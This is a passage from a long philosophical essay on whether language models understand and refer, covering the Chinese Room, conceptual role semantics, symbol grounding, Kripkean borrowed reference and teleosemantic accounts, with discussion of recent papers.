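The slowness doesn't show that there is no understanding. Dennett thinks speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly can't look after itself. But if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The figures do show how little of the process we picture when we imagine a man looking up squiggles in a book.

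They also suggest why he would find no meaning in his work. If someone showed him a table of his neurons' firing rates, recorded while he read about the burned hamburger, he would not recognise it as a thought about a hamburger, or as a thought at all, even though he had understood the story. So we can't tell whether a process involves understanding by asking whether someone working through its details can see any meaning in them.

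### Does it matter that the weights were learned?

Schank's group knew what happens in restaurants and wrote it into their program. The instructions people write for a language model are for doing arithmetic, and would be the same for a Welsh-language model. Everything the model has learned about Chinese is in its weights, which a training procedure set. Searle said in 1980 that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. This claim is harder to make about programmers who may know no Chinese, though Searle could still make it about the users.

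Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models have made the Chinese Room obsolete. Searle's rulebook goes straight from one string of symbols to another. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, like coordinates on a map, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together. On a simple map with one axis for deadliness and another for speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). The model uses its much larger map to work out a reply. A model that also takes images can identify an apple in front of a camera.

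Searle would probably answer that (8, 3) is just another squiggle. The man in the room could look up both positions and calculate the distance between them without learning that either word stood for an animal. As for the apple, Searle's original paper already considered a robot with a camera. His third premise covers every program, so if it is true, it is also true of programs with learned weights.

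The weights matter more to the systems reply. *Verbal parity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the room as a whole could understand Chinese if it contained a model of how things in the world are related. The post mentions an experiment in which a language model trained on written chess moves kept track of where the pieces were. A system like this has more claim to understand chess than Block's table, which only finds the next line in a list of conversations. If language models contain many such models of the world, it is more plausible that the whole system understands, though this doesn't refute someone who thinks no program could.

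People still disagree about how the argument applies to language models. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in *Verbal parity*, said that the words of one of Google's language models don't mean anything and called the model "a spreadsheet for words". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank wrote in 2015 that no computer can understand what you tell it. But the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they say, in the way that people understand quantum mechanics when they can use the equations without knowing why they hold. In 2024 ChatGPT wrote that it understood English words, and then, when asked about Searle, that it didn't truly understand meaning. Neither answer is much use as evidence, and the same is true of a model's reports of its feelings.

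### If the argument is sound

If Searle is right, someone or something can answer every question in Chinese perfectly without understanding the language. This would refute the full sufficiency premise, that whoever uses a language competently understands it. In Searle's view, counting action as part of competence wouldn't save the premise, because a robot could act on what it heard and still understand nothing.

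Even if Searle is right, language models might still understand something. He concludes that running a program is not enough *by itself* for understanding, but a machine that runs a program might understand for some other reason. The man in the room, for example, runs the Chinese program and also understands English. Searle says he has not tried to show that computers can't think, or that only living things can, and he leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine out of silicon.

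It also wouldn't follow that competence is no evidence of understanding. Some of Searle's critics asked him about a robot that behaved exactly like a person and had a computer simulating a whole human brain. Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would change his view if he found out that a formal program explained everything the robot did, because he thinks we would then have no reason to believe that it understood. But an explanation based on the program may not compete with one based on understanding, just as an explanation based on a model's training may not. If they don't compete, the robot's behaviour can still be evidence that it understands.

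## Whether a word's role among other words gives it meaning

In Searle's room, the rules connect Chinese symbols only with other Chinese symbols, and Searle thought that such rules could never give the symbols meaning. But much of knowing a word is knowing how it connects with other words. Conceptual role semantics holds that an expression gets its meaning from its conceptual role, which is its place in a network of inferences and, on wider versions, in perception and action. If a role among words were enough for meaning, a language model could know what "hamburger" means without ever encountering a hamburger.

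### What "and" and "bachelor" allow us to infer

The word "and" is the easiest case. David Chalmers describes its role in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, and it comes to three moves:

- from P and Q, accepted separately, to "P and Q"
- from "P and Q" to P
- from "P and Q" to Q

"And" doesn't name anything, and someone who reliably makes these moves doesn't seem to have missed any part of its meaning.

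"Bachelor" has a role of the same kind. If Tom is an unmarried man, we may call him a bachelor, and if he is a bachelor, we may conclude that he is a man and has no wife. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* similarly describes having the concept "vixen" as being ready to infer "vixen" from "female fox", and "mammal" from "vixen". But hardly anyone would call the Pope a bachelor, though he is an unmarried man, perhaps because we expect a bachelor to be free to marry. It is hard to say whether this expectation is part of the word's meaning or just something we believe about bachelors.

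Ned Block, who imagined the lookup table, also helped to develop this account of meaning. In *Semantics, conceptual role*, Block (1998) includes in a thought's role both what it causes and what it would have caused in other circumstances. He leaves out effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as any boost that happy thoughts might give to someone's immune system.

### Moves into language and out of it

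In 1954 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished three kinds of move that language users make. A driver sees a traffic light and thinks "The light is red", which takes her from perception into language. She infers "I must stop", which is a move within language. Then she brakes, which takes her from language to action.

A system that has dealt only with text only makes moves from words to other words. This was Putnam's complaint about the machine that talks about apples. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory that explains meaning by inference must link "this is a cat" to seeing cats and to what people then do.

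Philosophers disagree about whether a conceptual role extends beyond the thinker's body. A "solipsistic" role covers only what goes on inside her, though the term doesn't imply that she doubts whether anyone else exists. A non-solipsistic role also covers her dealings with the things around her. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, "water" has the same solipsistic role for two men but different non-solipsistic ones, because one drinks H₂O and the other XYZ. In *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman calls the word "nonsolipsistic" redundant because he thinks every conceptual role has to include the surroundings, as he says Sellars's version already did.

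Block's "two-factor" view separates two parts of meaning that Harman combines, a word's role inside the head and its relation to the world. In the Twin Earth example, the two men's words have the same role but refer to different things. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different roles, which is why someone could believe that they were two different stars. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what makes a word's role fit what it refers to. Nothing in the theory seems to prevent a word from having the inferential role of "water" while referring to the number four.

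William Rapaport thinks the internal factor is enough to explain how a speaker understands her language. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, he defends the claim Searle denied, that syntax suffices for semantics. So a model trained only on text might have everything it needs to understand language on Rapaport's view, one of two factors on Block's, and only part of a conceptual role on Harman's.

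### How predicting text picks up roles

Linguists noticed long before language models that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces this "distributional hypothesis" to Zellig Harris in 1954. Suppose we count how often three words occur near "drink", "bag" and "path":

tea = (8, 6, 0)

coffee = (6, 8, 0)

gravel = (0, 6, 8)

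A common measure of similarity multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the length of each list. Each of these lists has length 10, since 8² + 6² = 10².

similarity(tea, coffee) = (48 + 48 + 0) / (10 × 10) = 0.96

similarity(tea, gravel) = (0 + 36 + 0) / (10 × 10) = 0.36

So the counts alone put tea closer to coffee than to gravel.

A language model learns lists of numbers, called embeddings, that do a similar job to these word counts. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, explains why they help with prediction. An older program that only counted sequences of words treated "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" as unrelated. A network that gives "likes" and "loves" similar numbers can apply what it learns from one sentence to the other. Current models also adjust the numbers to the context, so "play" gets different ones in "the children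 play" and "theatrical play". As Schüle says, one such list is "just a bunch of numbers" and means something only in relation to others, which is what conceptual role theorists say about words.

These relations among words can match relations among things because people write about things. If a book had no map of France but gave enough of the distances between French towns, a reader could draw the map, although she couldn't tell which way was north or whether she had drawn a mirror image. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites a study by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which. It also cites Lample and colleagues, who translated between languages by lining up their word embeddings, without knowing in advance which words matched.

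### Postage stamps made of glass

Piantadosi and Hill concluded that language models probably already have some of what gives our own words their meaning. They were replying to Bender and Koller, who objected that a system trained only on text has no access to what its words refer to.

But we understand "perpetual motion machine", which can't exist, and "aphid-sized accordion", though presumably nobody has made one. A treaty stays in force even if someone burns the paper it is written on. Piantadosi and Hill argue that even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. We would call all of these stamps because you pay for them and attach them to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards extended what "payment" covers, we knew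 at once that we could buy stamps with them.

They think a model can learn such roles from text because people who had the concepts wrote it, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters for some words and not others. A model that could not pick out a coconut would lack part of the role of "coconut", much as people lacked part of the role of "water" before they knew it was H₂O.

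These examples show that a word can have meaning without referring to anything, and that nobody learns "postage stamp" by going through all possible stamps. They don't show that reference adds nothing when a word does refer. Piantadosi and Hill also say that you can determine what a word refers to if you have the right relationships between concepts, which is much less certain. We also can't tell from their argument which models have the right relationships. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, and say that we have to look at how a model's internal states relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a survey from the same year in which about half of the researchers in language processing thought that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

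### "It's an apple, so it's a fruit"

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) develop the idea using Robert Brandom's work, which explains meaning by the inferences that speakers hold one another to. Sellars thought that "It's an apple, so it's a fruit" is a good inference as it stands, though a logician might say it leaves out the premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa think that language models infer in Sellars's way, because they learn from text in which people make such inferences without stating the premise, and nobody programs rules of logic into them. Models do learn this way, but a trained model might still have picked up the general premise and be applying it.

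They also admit that text-only models don't quite fit Brandom's theory, which gives perception a role in meaning. Such models fit only a more extreme version, hyper-inferentialism, which leaves perception out. Models that also take images might fit Brandom's own theory.

Fodor and Lepore had objected to all theories of this kind. They argued that the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its words, but its inferential role doesn't. Someone may infer "It's dangerous" from "It's a brown cow", but not from "It's brown" or "It's a cow". The obvious reply is that only some inferences belong to a word's meaning. "Bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what "bachelor" means, whereas the truth of "Brown cows are dangerous" depends on facts about cows. Arai and Tsugawa reject this distinction, as the philosopher W. V. Quine did, and point out that a model learns both kinds of sentence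 in the same way. But without the distinction, all inferences seem to count towards a word's meaning.

### The farmer and her nephew

If every inference a speaker would make from "cow" contributes to what she means by it, then a farmer and her nephew from the city mean different things by the word, because only she infers that a cow standing apart from the herd may be about to calve. If he said that cows aren't dangerous and she said that they are, they wouldn't be disagreeing. A language model's words would also all change their meanings a little whenever its developers trained it further. Philosophers call this consequence holism, and Millière and Buckner list it among the main problems for the claim that models learn meaning from words' roles among other words.

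The usual reply is that the farmer and her nephew mean *similar* things, which is enough for a conversation. But it is hard to say what makes two roles similar. Both speakers connect "cow" with "milk", which is a similarity only if they mean roughly the same by "milk", and that depends on further connections. The translations without a dictionary suggest an answer. Lample and colleagues found which words matched by comparing the whole pattern of one language with the whole pattern of another. So we can compare roles without first assuming that any words mean the same, although we still have to decide how much similarity is enough. Someone who accepts Block's second factor can add that the farmer and her nephew are talking about the same animals, whatever each infers about them.

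### Three hills

Comparing patterns can show whether two networks of words have the same shape, but a network can keep its shape while its words refer to different things. Suppose a very small language has only names for three British hills and the expression "is higher than". From highest to lowest, the hills are Ben Nevis, Snowdon and Scafell Pike. The table gives the usual interpretation of this language and a strange one, listing the ordered pairs of hills to which "is higher than" applies in each.

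| Expression | Usual interpretation | Strange interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ben Nevis" | Ben Nevis | Snowdon |
| "Snowdon" | Snowdon | Scafell Pike |
| "Scafell Pike" | Scafell Pike | Ben Nevis |
| "is higher than" | (Ben Nevis, Snowdon), (Snowdon, Scafell Pike), (Ben Nevis, Scafell Pike) | (Snowdon, Scafell Pike), (Scafell Pike, Ben Nevis), (Snowdon, Ben Nevis) |

On the strange interpretation, "Ben Nevis is higher than Snowdon" is about Snowdon and Scafell Pike, and it is still true, because that pair is on the new list. "Scafell Pike is higher than Snowdon" is still false. This is so for every sentence in the language. If we write π for the swap that takes each hill to its replacement, R for the old list and R′ for the new one, then for any hills x and y

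(x, y) is in R if and only if (π(x), π(y)) is in R′

So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Longer sentences built with "not", "and" or "every" keep theirs too, because π uses each hill exactly once.

Putnam used the same method in *Reason, Truth and History* to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" as a sentence about cherries and trees without changing its truth value. The mathematician Max Newman had made a related point in 1928 against Russell, who thought we know only the structure of the physical world. If we know only that some relation puts three things in order, we know only that there are three of them, because any three things can be put in some order.

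In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) apply a similar argument to language models. They imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but whose words have very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights as a model trained on English and give the same answers. They think that only a speaker's intentions could settle which meaning is right, and that models have no such intentions.

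Even "and" may need some connection with action to have meaning, though not with any particular thing. An AND-gate, a common component of computer circuits, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, but the 1s could stand for high voltages or bright lights. If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the same component computes "or". With a person, we can rule out this interpretation by watching what she does. If she accepts "There's a bus at six and a train at seven", she is prepared to rely on either.

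Defenders of conceptual roles can reply that the hills argument applies to people too. Someone could reinterpret everything in my head in the same way, and I would still mean Snowdon by "Snowdon". They can also say, as Lewis did about plus and quus, that being higher is a more natural thing to mean than the relation on the new list. Harman gives the best reply, which is that our words also have roles in perception and action. Hikers say "higher" when they have had to climb, and they look down on what they call "lower". If that makes "is higher than" stand for being higher, only the usual interpretation makes the right sentences true, so fixing what this expression stands for also fixes what the three names stand for. Fixing only what "Ben Nevis" stands for would not be enough, since an interpretation could still swap the other two hills.

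So text alone does not determine what its words refer to, but a few well-chosen connections with the world might be enough to determine the rest. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which language models matched their words to real colours after only a few examples. Borchmann reports a similar idea from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who said that we can define most words using other words but have to take some for granted, like axioms in mathematics. A model's defenders might look for these connections in its cameras or in the people who wrote its training text.

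### Association and inference

A model might also fail to capture even the inferences between sentences. The similarity score for "tea" and "coffee" is the same in either order, but inference has a direction. We can infer "It's a fruit" from "It's an apple", but not the reverse. "Hot" and "cold" occur in very similar contexts, although each rules out the other. Millière and Buckner note in an earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), that conceptual role semantics traditionally requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. Some of the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite is only about similarity.

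A defender can answer that a model does more than compare embeddings. It can give "fruit" a high probability after "An apple is a kind of" without giving "apple" a high probability after "A fruit is a kind of". We can also test it as Block's definition suggests, by changing the circumstances. If we tell a model that Tom, a lifelong bachelor, got married this morning, it should stop calling him a bachelor and allow that he may now have a mother-in-law. A model that kept getting this right in unfamiliar stories would be drawing inferences, however it had learned to. Millière and Buckner raise the possibility that it would only be simulating inference, because nothing commits it to standing by what it has said.

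### What text leaves out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested what models learn about the parts of a word's role that involve the senses and the body. They used two sets of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the rated features were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much they experience it by using their hands. Four language models rated the same words with nearly the same instructions, covering 5,553 words for the first seven features and up to 4,442 for the others. Because the models had responded that they had no bodies, the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing.

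They then compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Trained on | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
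| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison probably favors the models, because one person's ratings are erratic, whereas a model's may be closer to an average of what many people would say. GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness matched individuals' ratings better than those individuals' ratings matched one another. This likely advantage makes the models' poor results for movement more striking. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe movements in writing, or may learn about them mainly by making them.

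They also found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely connected with sight. The strength of this connection accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement, but for only 26% when they compared Gemini with PaLM. This suggests that learning from images helps, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. Gemini also learned from images, but did no better than the text-only models on the senses in the table. And the newer DeepSeek-V3, trained on text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. So text may contain more about the senses than the older models extracted from it.

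Good ratings would not show that a model knows what a flower smells like, because someone who had never smelled anything could learn from books that people enjoy the scent of roses. Models also seem to use such knowledge less than people do when nobody asks for it.

### Where a role is enough

The account works best for words that we could reinterpret, as in the example of the hills, without losing anything. Arithmetic would be the same if "1", "2" and "3" stood for other things in the same arrangement, so knowing what "7" means in arithmetic may just be knowing its place among the numbers. Shopping for seven apples takes more, as in Wittgenstein's example of the shopkeeper, because someone has to count them. "And" and "not" are like numbers in arithmetic, in that knowing what they mean may just be knowing their role among other words. The account also works well for "bachelor", "treaty"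 and "checkmate", because what makes something a treaty is mostly what people may conclude and do because of it.

The idea that a word's role among other words gives it meaning works less well for colours and tastes. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born blind had colour concepts much like those of sighted people. A blind woman may know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and that a red tomato is ripe, but she can't tell a red cup from a green one by looking. Someone could also know everything written about bitterness and not recognise it in coffee. Both people know much of what these words mean. Whether they lack part of the meaning or only an experience depends on whether understanding has to include the experience.

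Proper names are the hardest case for the view that a word's role among other words gives it meaning, because very little follows from the fact that someone is called Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people share the name. A model can use the context to narrow down who is meant, for instance to the boxer who beat George Foreman in 1974. But on Twin Earth another boxer called Muhammad Ali beat another George Foreman in the same year, and people there have written exactly the same things about him.

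## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

Nothing anyone has written distinguishes our Muhammad Ali from the other boxer of that name. So if a language model trained on our texts refers to our Ali, something besides the pattern of words must connect it with him, and sceptics think nothing does.

### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols connect to the things they are about and not only to other symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his best-known example. A learner who knows no language gets a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word the learner looks up leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out that one of them means "horse". Harnad thought the symbols in a computer program were likewise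 connected only to other symbols. People can interpret them, but then their meaning depends on the interpreters.

Bender and Koller illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one castaway in the other's place. It manages small talk. Then the castaway writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not help her, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

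Language models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller may still be right about the octopus, since it had listened to only two people, whereas a model learns from an enormous amount of writing about bears and sticks. But the sceptic can't rely on the machine failing, so Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an octopus whose answers are always good, and the castaways may never notice the change. Its messages still seem to have no meaning of their own, because the octopus has only ever dealt with signals.

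In both stories, the learner has access only to words. Harnad's learner sees only definitions. The octopus is better off, since its signals come from people who are dealing with coconuts and bears, but it can't look at the islands. These stories described the language models of 2020 fairly well. Many models of 2026 also take images, run programs and search for information, and their developers train them on tasks that the models can complete or fail. When a model runs a program it has written and gets an error message, the message is still text, but it depends on what the program did and not on what people tend to write about programs. A sceptic can reply that images and error messages also reach the model as numbers, and Davidson thought that even a camera would not make a machine's word "dog" mean *dog*. So we need to know what kind of connection makes a word refer.

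### Borrowing a name

Kripke gave an influential answer for names in *Naming and Necessity*. Someone attaches a name to a person or thing, as parents do with a baby. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and someone who uses it today refers to the person or thing at the start of the chain, even if the chain began before she was born. Cappelen and Dever stress in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that on this view the reference of a name doesn't depend on how a neural network processes it.

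Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the idea to models. They imagine Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He texts this news to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it. Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anybody. Unlike the ants, Luke can refer to Peano, despite knowing nothing about him, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

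A model trained on that sentence got the name from the same people. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the sceptic has misdescribed what models learn from. The words in training text have a history as well as a form, and that history can give a word its reference even if the learner knows nothing about it. This would explain how a model could refer to our Muhammad Ali without being able to tell him from his double on Twin Earth, just as we can.

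They also imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with only a screen that responds to his brainwaves and displays text. Somehow he learns to write messages, such as "Get me out of here!" and the one about Peano. They expect most people would say that he refers to Peano. I agree, since none of us has met Peano either. I am less sure that Izzy knows what he is asking for when he asks to get out. He is also a human being who presumably means something by his messages, so we can't use his case to decide whether a speaker without intentions could refer.

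### Napoleon the aardvark

On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I am not referring to the emperor when I call the aardvark by that name. If a model intends nothing, it seems unable to meet this condition.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be minimal, since a child can refer to Napoleon without ever having thought about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether a model could have even a minimal intention. Several philosophers have tried to do without the intention, and Millière and Buckner compare their proposals. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model's design can serve the same purpose as the intention, which was to keep later uses of a name consistent with earlier ones, because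 developers build models to reproduce the patterns of earlier use. Pepp drops the requirement altogether. She points out that people sometimes refer involuntarily and that children refer before they can have sophisticated intentions, and concludes that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on. For Borg, a model's words have the content they have in English because their use defers to the community of English speakers. Lederman and Mahowald compare the model to a photocopier, whose copies mean what the original meant.

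All four can accept that the model understands nothing, but they need to explain which earlier use a name comes from. Suppose a woman tells a model that she has an aardvark called Napoleon and asks what to feed him. The model answers, "Napoleon will need termites." Historians have used the name far more often than she has, yet the answer is plainly about the aardvark. Neither a general design for continuing past usage nor repetition as such explains this. The natural explanation is that this occurrence of the name depends on her message. If she had said that Napoleon was a tortoise, the model would have recommended leaves. Lederman and Mahowald can give this explanation most easily, because they count the user's message among the human writing from which a model's words get their meaning.

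*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's names are not links in human chains of communication, but can still refer because of what its designers intended. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch's appeal to the causal theory is needlessly controversial.

### A sentence that nobody wrote

A language model mostly writes new sentences, unlike a photocopier, which only repeats them. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain how a new sentence could still have borrowed meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers because of what she believes and intends. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic reference. The same word on a photocopy refers derivatively, even if the photocopy was made because a loose page blew into a broken copier.

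Imagine a program that copies single words at random from a library. Lederman and Mahowald think that each copied "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put the words in that order. A second program copies a whole sentence and replaces the name with another. If it turns the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, even though nobody ever wrote it, because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure.

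Grammatical structure isn't enough to give a sentence meaning, since similar word swaps can produce "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald therefore require that a model be sensitive to whether its training text is *intelligible*, so that it produces sense when trained on sense and gibberish when trained on gibberish. Current models seem to meet this requirement, so their sentences can inherit meaning from people even if no one has written them before.

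### A chimney called Blim

Newly coined names are harder to explain. Suppose I ask a model to draw a house out of keyboard characters and make up names for its parts. It draws a crooked chimney, labels it "Blim", and then writes that Blim is taller than the door. "Blim" seems to refer to the chimney. But nobody who wrote the training text used the name for this chimney, which didn't exist until the model drew it.

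Lederman and Mahowald proposed a test of this kind and assumed models would pass it. They did run a simpler one, asking GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for that person and state some true facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name refers to Robespierre.

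If all of a model's reference is borrowed, some person must have supplied the reference of "Blim". It might have been the people who rated the model's answers during its further training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without such training could also name a chimney. It might have been the model's makers, just as a very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But another team might have built an identical model only to calculate the probabilities of sentences. I might have supplied it by asking for the names, but a program that generates random requests could have produced the same request by chance. Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising option is that the reference comes from whoever reads the answer. But a reader can also find a sentence in marks that the wind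 has left in sand, and those marks refer to nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest a simpler explanation, that the model *intends* "Blim" to name the chimney. On a view called interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Supposing that the model has this intention helps to predict what it will do if I ask it to make Blim shorter. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that models have intentions, though they don't claim to have proved interpretationism itself. Pepp suggests that the model may need only a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind.

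Someone who believes in borrowed reference has another reply, at least about the chimney. If the model writes "I'll call the chimney Blim", every word except "Blim" is already in use, and English speakers have long introduced names with such sentences. If the existing words can pick out the chimney, they can presumably give "Blim" its reference, just as the existing words in a definition give a new word its meaning.

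The name "Marion Starlight" is a better case for Lederman and Mahowald, because no sentence identifies who it refers to. Much of what GPT-4 wrote fits both Robespierre and Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and were guillotined on the same day. If the name referred to Robespierre all along, something in the model must have made it so. Asking the model afterwards would not settle this, because it might select one of the two men only when we ask.

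### An argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's words mean anything, old or new. Their argument is short.

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So what they produce has no literal meaning.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what Sita said is false, and that her intention must therefore have determined which kind of bat her word referred to. They think something similar holds for all words, because any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and a speaker has to pick out the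 conventions of one of them. She can do this without thinking about conventions, as long as she has a concept of the animal and that concept explains why she says "bat".

To support the second premise, they point out that software cuts text into tokens that often aren't meaningful units. The same kind of network can also learn from proteins, and they see nothing in the network that marks its numbers as standing for words. "Bat" gets the same numbers whichever bat is meant. They also argue that, since developers train models to predict tokens, a model could intend only to predict tokens.

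The point about "bat" is true only of the network's first step. As Schüle notes, the numbers that represent a word then change with its context. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea answers this kind of argument much as Kurzweil answered Searle, by pointing out that an account of neurons firing wouldn't mention intentions either. Neither reply shows that models have intentions, but together they leave the second premise with little support.

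Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a speaker can borrow a meaning. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which sort was meant, her word means whatever the first speaker meant. But they agree with Kripke that she has to defer to that speaker, and they think deferring requires a concept, which a model lacks. They also doubt that causal history alone could determine what a word refers to. Suppose most of a model's training text about people called Muhammad is about the boxer. They ask whether the model refers to the boxer when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. The aardvark example suggests that it doesn't, because the name in that message comes from the customer's own details.

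They agree that a photocopy has meaning, because the copier preserves the meaning of the original. But they say a model responds only to statistics, and would have learned the same weights from the texts of their imaginary community, which look just like English but mean something else. A photocopier would also make the same copy of a page from that community, and the copy would mean whatever the page meant there. The example shows that the machine doesn't determine what its words mean, but anyone who thinks their meaning is borrowed already believes that, so it doesn't count against borrowed meaning.

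The photocopier example also shows that the first premise is too strong. Someone must have meant something by the words, but it need not be whoever or whatever produced this copy. With the premise weakened in this way, the conclusion follows only if a model rearranges words so much that their meaning is lost. The program that swaps names suggests that words can be rearranged without losing their meaning.

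Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs can be useful even if they mean nothing. We pretend that a competent speaker produced them, and we often learn something true from the "ersatz" meaning this gives them. An awkward consequence is that if a pregnant woman asks a model whether a dangerous drug is safe and gets the answer that it is, that answer isn't literally false.

### Content from training

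A word with borrowed meaning has only derived intentionality, like the words on a page. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a model's internal states are about the world without anyone interpreting them. Their account comes from theories of how brain states represent things. On this account, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and exists because carrying that information was useful.

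The second condition requires the state to have a function. A heart both pumps and thuds, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. Certain neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges for the same sort of reason. If one fires when there is no edge, as happens in some optical illusions, it misrepresents what is there. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent anything because it has no such function.

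Models can meet the first condition through their training text. Some of the people who wrote about uranium in that text had handled it, and others had learned from those who had, which is how most of us know about uranium too. The second condition is harder to meet, because training rewards a model for predicting what people have written, whether or not it is true, as the example of Sacramento showed. A part of the network that helps to predict a false sentence is still doing what it was trained to do. So the function of keeping track of the world has to come from something more than predicting words.

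Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's words can refer to the world because of later training that rewards accuracy. Raters compare two answers and prefer the true one, and training then strengthens the internal states that made the true answer more likely. These states persist because they carry information about the world, which means they can also misrepresent it. More tentatively, they suggest that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that tracked the position on the board, because this helped it predict the next legal move. Few subjects are as orderly as a board game, so they expect this to happen only in limited areas.

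On this account, whether a network's states represent anything depends more on how it was trained than on whether it has a camera or a robot body. If a network's weights matched those of a trained model by chance, its states would represent nothing, like Swampman's thoughts on Davidson's view, though a little further training would begin to change that. A camera is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a network that only learns to match pictures with captions succeeds whenever the match is right. A robot body adds nothing if the language model planning its movements never learns from whether they worked. But in a post looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. Some of these systems' states survive training because they help the robot act successfully.

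Grindrod objects that it would be odd for a relatively marginal stage of training to determine whether a model's words are about anything, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a model is has no bearing on whether its words are about anything, since quite simple organisms have states that represent things.

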